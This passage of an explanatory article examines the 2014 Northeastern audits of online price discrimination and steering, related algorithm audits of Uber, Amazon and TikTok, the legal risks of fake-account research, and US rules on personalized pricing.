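Home Depot did not dispute the findings but denied "intentionally steering search results". The researchers accepted that the differences might come from separately built desktop and mobile sites, but someone searching on a phone would have seen the more expensive selection whatever the cause.

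### Random groups at Expedia

The method at first appeared to have failed on Expedia. In the operating-system test, two accounts presented as Chrome on Windows 7, so their pages should have matched, but their Jaccard index averaged 0.4 over ten days. One of the two accounts perfectly matched accounts from unrelated tests, including one posing as Internet Explorer.

Hannak and colleagues compared all 12 accounts from the login, browser and operating-system tests with one another. The accounts fell into three groups unrelated to the features being tested. The researchers suspected that Expedia was running an A/B test that assigned each visitor to a group based on a random cookie.

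To test whether Expedia used cookies to assign users to groups, the researchers ran a browser that deleted its cookies after every request. This browser switched between groups, as it would if cookies determined the group. About 62% of its pages matched the first group, 21% the second and 9% the third, while 7% matched none. Accounts that kept their cookies stayed in one group for weeks, until Expedia reshuffled them on April 21. Hotels.com, which belonged to the same company, also had three groups.

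The first two groups of visitors saw nearly the same hotels, with a Jaccard index of about 0.9 in the paper's table, although the paper describes the three groups' hotels as "highly disjoint". Only the third group saw very different hotels, and it included just one of the 12 accounts.

The first two groups saw more expensive hotels near the top. Wilson gives their average price as $187 a night, compared with $170 for the third group. Each hotel's price was the same for everyone, so this was steering without price discrimination. In the paper's summary, Expedia steered "a subset of users" toward more expensive hotels. That subset accounted for 83% of the cookie-free browser's pages, so it would be just as accurate to say that Expedia steered a small minority toward cheaper hotels.

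Wilson told Marketplace's *Want the best price online?* (2014) that the team had expected "clear your cookies" to be the best advice for shoppers. But Expedia randomly assigned shoppers who cleared their cookies to a new group, and most of these assignments led to the more expensive listings.

Two Expedia managers confirmed by phone that both sites ran extensive A/B tests. A spokesman told Dwoskin that the tests showed the company which features customers appreciated, and that Expedia did not manipulate prices. Wilson suggested to Science News that a site might use such a test to learn whether people book more expensive hotels when it lists them first.

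### Whether a random group is personalization

The paper's methods section gives A/B tests as an example of noise that the control pair should remove, but its results section presents Expedia's test groups as a new form of personalization. The argument for calling them personalization is that Expedia chose the listings by reading a cookie in the visitor's browser, and that the same person kept getting them for weeks. However, the cookie was random and carried no information about the person, so a rich customer and a poor one had the same chance of landing in the more expensive groups.

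The White House economists listed random price experiments, steering, and prices customized with personal data as three separate strategies. In 2015 they judged that experiments and steering were common on some sites but that personalized pricing was still limited. Expedia's test combined randomness with steering, and no one has identified any personal data that it used.

Cooprider and Nassiri write in *Science of Experimentation at Amazon* that Amazon does not show different customers different prices at the same time, because it considers that price discrimination. Its price experiments therefore randomly assign products, rather than customers, to groups. Under this rule, a random price difference between customers would be discrimination even if nobody had been profiled. The rule would still allow Expedia's hotel test, which changed only the ranking.

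Expedia's random groups meet the researchers' definition of personalization, but they are not evidence that shops use what they know about people to get more money from them, which was the worry behind the audit. Excluding Expedia and Hotels.com, the researchers found five sites that responded to a fake account's login, device or past behavior.

### Higher prices without a known cause

None of these findings explains why volunteers saw higher prices than the automated browsers. Membership lowered prices at Cheaptickets and Orbitz, so volunteers who were members should have seen lower prices there. None of the volunteers used a phone, so the mobile effects can't be the cause. Volunteers' prices also differed on the rental-car sites, where no feature of the fake accounts changed anything.

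The volunteers used ordinary browsers and the controls used automation software, which could itself have caused differences in the results. But if a site had priced automated browsers differently, nearly every volunteer's prices should have differed from the control's, and only a small minority's did.

Location could plausibly explain the price differences at Home Depot. The volunteers' searches all came from one address in Boston, but a cookie might still have identified a customer's local store. For CBS News' *How To Avoid Price Discrimination While Online Shopping*, producers around the country looked up the same artificial Christmas tree on the company's site. It cost $399 in Dallas and $438 in Boston and Minneapolis, and Home Depot said its prices could depend on location. Such regional pricing would count as price discrimination in the audit, though it need not involve any judgment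 about the individual shopper.

The team also did not test browser fingerprints, the combinations of screen size, plug-ins, language and other settings by which a site can recognize a computer. In *An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints*, Hupperich, Tatang and colleagues (2017) ran searches with 332 real fingerprints on several accommodation sites and a rental-car site. They found that prices varied with location but depended on the fingerprint only in isolated cases, and they found no systematic discrimination. Fingerprints are therefore an unlikely explanation for the 2014 differences, though the later study cannot rule them out for other sites three years earlier.

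The remaining possible explanations are years of browsing and buying, combinations of features, or a price experiment that an old cookie had enrolled someone in. The volunteers' results are good evidence that a few customers saw higher prices because of something their browsers sent, but much weaker evidence that a site had judged those customers willing to pay more.

Expedia disputed that there were any differences in its rental car prices. Dan Friedman, one of the two managers on the call, said the company did not practice price discrimination on rental cars. According to the project page at Northeastern University, the researchers rechecked their data and again found that volunteers saw altered prices significantly more often than the controls did. The page offers the data for download to anyone who doubts this, but the download, like the one for the Google study, contains only the fake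 accounts' results.

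## The audits' place in early algorithm auditing and in the debate over personalized prices

Before the Northeastern audits, other researchers had treated noise as a measurement problem and found that online prices varied. In 2010, *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems*, by Guha, Cheng and Francis, proposed ways to compare online ads despite the high level of noise in how networks distribute them.

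A team in Spain found in its first paper, in 2012, that prices of e-books and office supplies varied with the shopper's location and with the page that had sent the shopper to the store. The team widened its search with a browser extension, described in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2013). When a user highlighted a price, the extension requested the same product page from 14 places around the world. Between January and May 2013, 340 users in 18 countries made 1,500 of these checks. The team then checked the prices of up to 100 products every day for a week at each of 21 retailers where differences had turned up.

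At most of these retailers, the same product's price varied by 10% to 30% between locations. For some cheap products, the highest price was three times the lowest. Mikians and colleagues kept only differences too large for exchange rates to explain, and checked by hand that taxes and shipping were not responsible. Shoppers in the United States and Brazil tended to get lower prices than those in Europe, and Finland was the most expensive location overall. Home Depot charged more in New York than in Chicago, but about the same in Boston and Los Angeles. This makes location a more likely explanation for the Home Depot price differences the 2014 audit left unexplained.

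The Spanish team also trained one browser profile to look wealthy and another to look thrifty. With place and time held fixed, the two profiles got the same prices.

To limit noise, Mikians and colleagues sent their requests at almost the same moment and repeated them. With repetition alone, they could easily have missed fixed test groups like Expedia's, which the Northeastern team noticed because it ran duplicate browsers.

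The Northeastern team's contribution was to use duplicates throughout its experiments and to study real people's accounts alongside fake ones. The team also published its code and the fake accounts' data, so others could reuse the method.

### Five kinds of audit

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, connected this kind of work to audit studies in social science, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. Those studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords or employers, whereas an online audit usually targets one company, which therefore has a strong reason to resist it.

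Their historical example was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM. Travel agents noticed that it often listed an American flight first even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the airline had built the system to favor its own flights. In 1984, US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. A later version of SABRE supplied the technology behind Expedia and Travelocity, two of the sites in the 2014 price audit.

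Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an online platform.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Examines the platform's software | Companies keep it secret, and its behavior depends on the data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their normal results | Causes are hard to separate |
| Scraping audit | Sends many automated requests | Legal risk, and no controlled comparison |
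| Sock puppet audit | Creates fake users with chosen traits | Legal risk, and false data on the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people as testers | Cost |

The Northeastern team combined a crowdsourced audit with a sock puppet audit. Sandvig and colleagues wrote that these two designs differ only in whether the tester is a person or a program. They considered crowdsourcing the most promising design, and expected legal problems to make sock puppet audits impractical in many important cases.

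The paid participants in the Northeastern audits also searched with their own cookies and histories, which brought that stage closer to a noninvasive user audit.

Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, call the 2014 list the foundational framework for audits done without a platform's help. They conclude that outsiders can do meaningful audits, though a platform's cooperation makes it much easier to identify causes precisely.

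### Audits of Uber, Amazon and TikTok

The Northeastern group next applied its method to prices that change with the market. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Le Chen, Mislove and Wilson studied surge pricing, which raises fares when passengers outnumber available drivers. For four weeks, they ran 43 imitation copies of the Uber app spread across midtown Manhattan and downtown San Francisco. Surge prices were in effect about 14% of the time in Manhattan and 57% in San Francisco. Some copies briefly received different surge prices from others in the same area, which Uber attributed to a bug.

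The same three researchers examined independent merchants on Amazon in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016). The 2014 audit had left out Amazon because of these merchants. Over four months, the researchers tracked every merchant selling any of 1,641 best-selling products and looked for sellers whose prices closely followed a competitor's. They found more than 500 sellers that were probably using pricing software.

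These two audits mainly concern dynamic pricing, in which a price changes over time with supply, demand or competition. Personalized pricing uses information about a particular shopper to estimate what that person will pay. Wilson drew this distinction in an interview with Northeastern Global News (2025) and noted that prices on Amazon can change every ten minutes. A price rise between two visits may therefore be dynamic pricing and is not by itself evidence of personalization.

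In 2026, Northeastern researchers used fake accounts to test whether TikTok's "Not Interested" button works. Piotr Sapiezynski, a co-author of the 2013 Google study, worked on the audit with the doctoral student Levi Kaplan. Each account first watched more than 200 videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, according to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* The researchers then copied the accounts with their viewing histories. Some copies marked further videos on the topic as "not interested", while others swiped past them.

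The button reduced the number of such videos more than swiping did in 10 of 15 runs (three of five for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for sports betting). If the button were no better than swiping, it would still come out ahead in 10 or more runs about 15% of the time, so this result is weak evidence unless the margins were large.

The researchers copied the accounts again to see what happened when they stopped using the button. Some topics began to return within minutes, and cooking came back especially quickly. Sapiezynski argued that a button that doesn't do what it promises could violate the European Union's Digital Services Act.

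### The legal risk of fake accounts

Many websites' terms of service forbid automated searches and fake accounts. Researchers in the United States feared that breaking those terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers. Sandvig and colleagues pointed to Andrew Auernheimer, who had been sentenced to three and a half years in prison over requests sent to a public AT&T website. (An appeals court threw out his conviction in April 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.) One of Sandvig's co-authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

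Even if auditors were never prosecuted, they might have been unable to publish in the journals of some scholarly associations, which held that researchers must never violate a platform's terms.

In 2016, Sandvig, Karrie Karahalios, Mislove, Wilson and the publisher of The Intercept challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in federal court. Mislove and Wilson wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the act. Because the planned research was legal under the act, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research.

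The ruling helped auditors, but other courts do not have to follow it, and it does not stop a company from closing fake accounts or suing for breach of contract. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) but left open whether written terms can make access unauthorized. Harpenau and colleagues still called the legal position uncertain in December 2025.

### Mislove on evidence and accountability

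Mislove spent a year and a half working at the White House and contributed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. He described that work to Pérez Colomé in a November 2024 interview for the Spanish newspaper El País, *Los algoritmos tienen el poder de influir en la gente*. One of the work's main aims was to set rules for the government's own use of AI. Mislove wanted agencies to notify people when an algorithm made a decision that could harm them, and to let them appeal.

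Ad platforms' software helps decide who sees an ad, and can show a job or housing ad mainly to one group even when the advertiser did not ask for this. Mislove also told Northeastern University that platforms should disclose when this happens and to whom, and let advertisers turn it off for ads that civil rights law might cover.

Mislove was more cautious about prices than many campaigners. In the El País interview, he recalled people complaining that two searches for the same flight had returned different prices. After a year of controlled experiments, his team found that the difference was almost always due to chance, with exceptions that depended on the device or the country. His general point was that seeing a difference does not prove an algorithm caused it. The 2014 paper covered hotels and rental cars, not flights, so he may have been speaking loosely or recalling other tests.

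He added that a system can take months or years to understand and may change while researchers are still designing the experiment. This seriously limits how useful audits are for enforcing the law.

### What companies can do, and what they have done

Campaigners and officials often call personalized pricing "surveillance pricing". According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), critics of the term include businesses, pricing experts and the current chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

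The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, began studying personalized pricing in July 2024 by ordering eight companies to describe their pricing tools. FTC staff (2025) summarized documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, and reported that the six had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing retailers and hardware stores.

Some of the tools recommend prices, some sort shoppers into groups, and others rank products. They can draw on a person's location, past purchases, and details such as how far the person scrolls down a page. In one example, a store identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers on the first page, which would be price steering.

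The summary's examples of tools in use, including the thermometer example, are all hypothetical. Several companies claimed that their products raised revenue by 2% to 5%, but these were their own figures. Some companies also denied that their tools set individual prices. The summary is therefore good evidence that the technology exists and that businesses buy it, but it provides little evidence of what any shopper paid.

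Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner and later chair, made a similar objection when the FTC voted 3–2 to let staff publish. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he complained of "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". In August 2026, the agency still described the extent of personalized pricing as "not well understood".

The Delta Air Lines case shows how easily people can confuse the two kinds of evidence. Lindsay Owens, who runs the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, told KQED that Delta had described to investors a pilot with Fetcherr, an Israeli AI pricing company. She had also found a Fetcherr paper that described an "exploitation phase" and promised revenue gains of nearly 10% in some cases. Delta told US senators in 2025 that it had never used, tested or planned individual fares based on personal data. Neither Fetcherr's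 sales document nor Delta's denial can settle whether it had.

The evidence of different prices is better for Instacart, a grocery delivery company. In a test published in December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers in four cities to look up the same groceries from the same stores at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was as much as 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it had assigned prices at random, without using personal data. It ended its price tests later that month.

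The Instacart test extended the simultaneous searches of the 2014 audit to groceries and found price differences on a far larger share of products. It shows that a company charged people different prices for the same item, which the Northeastern team would have called price discrimination, but not that anything about the shoppers determined who paid more. Researchers would need fake accounts and control pairs to test that.

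### For and against personalized prices

Supporters of personalized prices can cite the White House economists' argument about affordability. A company that can lower its price for one customer without lowering it for everyone may make sales it would otherwise lose, and competitors limit how much it can charge its other customers.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) studied personalized pricing in experiments with the prices that a recruitment website charged businesses. They estimated that it would increase the company's profits and lower the price for more than 60% of customers, but leave customers as a group worse off. The result supports both sides of the debate, depending on whether one considers the number of customers who would pay less or the total effect on customers. The experiments covered only one company's business customers, who may respond to prices differently from people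 buying food.

Opponents of personalized pricing argue that modern data changes the scale of an old practice. EPIC, a privacy organization, says retailers have always wanted to charge each customer the most that customer would pay, but until recently lacked the means. Personal data can reveal need as well as wealth, and someone who urgently needs a product may be willing to pay more without being richer. The data may also be wrong, and shoppers cannot correct data they do not know about.

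Competition may not protect consumers from harm by personalized prices if only some companies have the data to set them. Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou (2024) found that consumers can be worse off in that case than when every company, or none, can personalize prices.

People may also resent a personalized price as unfair, even when it saves money on average. Mislove said of consumers, "They feel like they're getting ripped off," in a press quotation collected in Northeastern Global News' *Alan Mislove*. Wilson objected specifically to prices based solely on race or gender, which he thought were clearly immoral and probably illegal.

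### Rules on disclosure

Since November 2025, a New York law has generally required a business that uses personal data to set an individual price to tell the customer: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law does not ban the practice or require the business to say which data it used.

The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) would go further. Where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business should disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for it and the types of data involved. The sentence New York requires would probably not be enough, because it gives neither the basis nor the types of data. The FTC would accept, for example, a clear notice that a price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases from the same store and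 account.

The FTC says that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright. It relies on its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices, and argues that a hidden personal price can mislead people into paying more than they otherwise would. Its hypothetical examples include a grocery chain that charges more for milk because a customer has several children, and a hotel that charges more because a guest is traveling to a funeral.

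The commission voted 2–0 to issue the proposal, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. It took public comments until September 2026. Even a final version would not bind companies or courts, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a business had broken an existing law.

Holland & Knight (2026) report aggressive state enforcement in New Jersey, Maryland, Connecticut and New York, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026) describe a growing number of class actions. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* called for both disclosure and limits on how businesses use personal data.

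The FTC suggests that shoppers who know about personalized pricing could avoid it by browsing privately or switching stores, though clearing cookies did not reliably help at Expedia in 2014.

The proposal would also not cover much of what the 2014 audit found, because it applies to prices and not to steering of the kind found at Expedia and Home Depot. It would probably not cover Instacart's tests either if the company assigned prices at random, as it said, because personal data would not have determined what each shopper paid.
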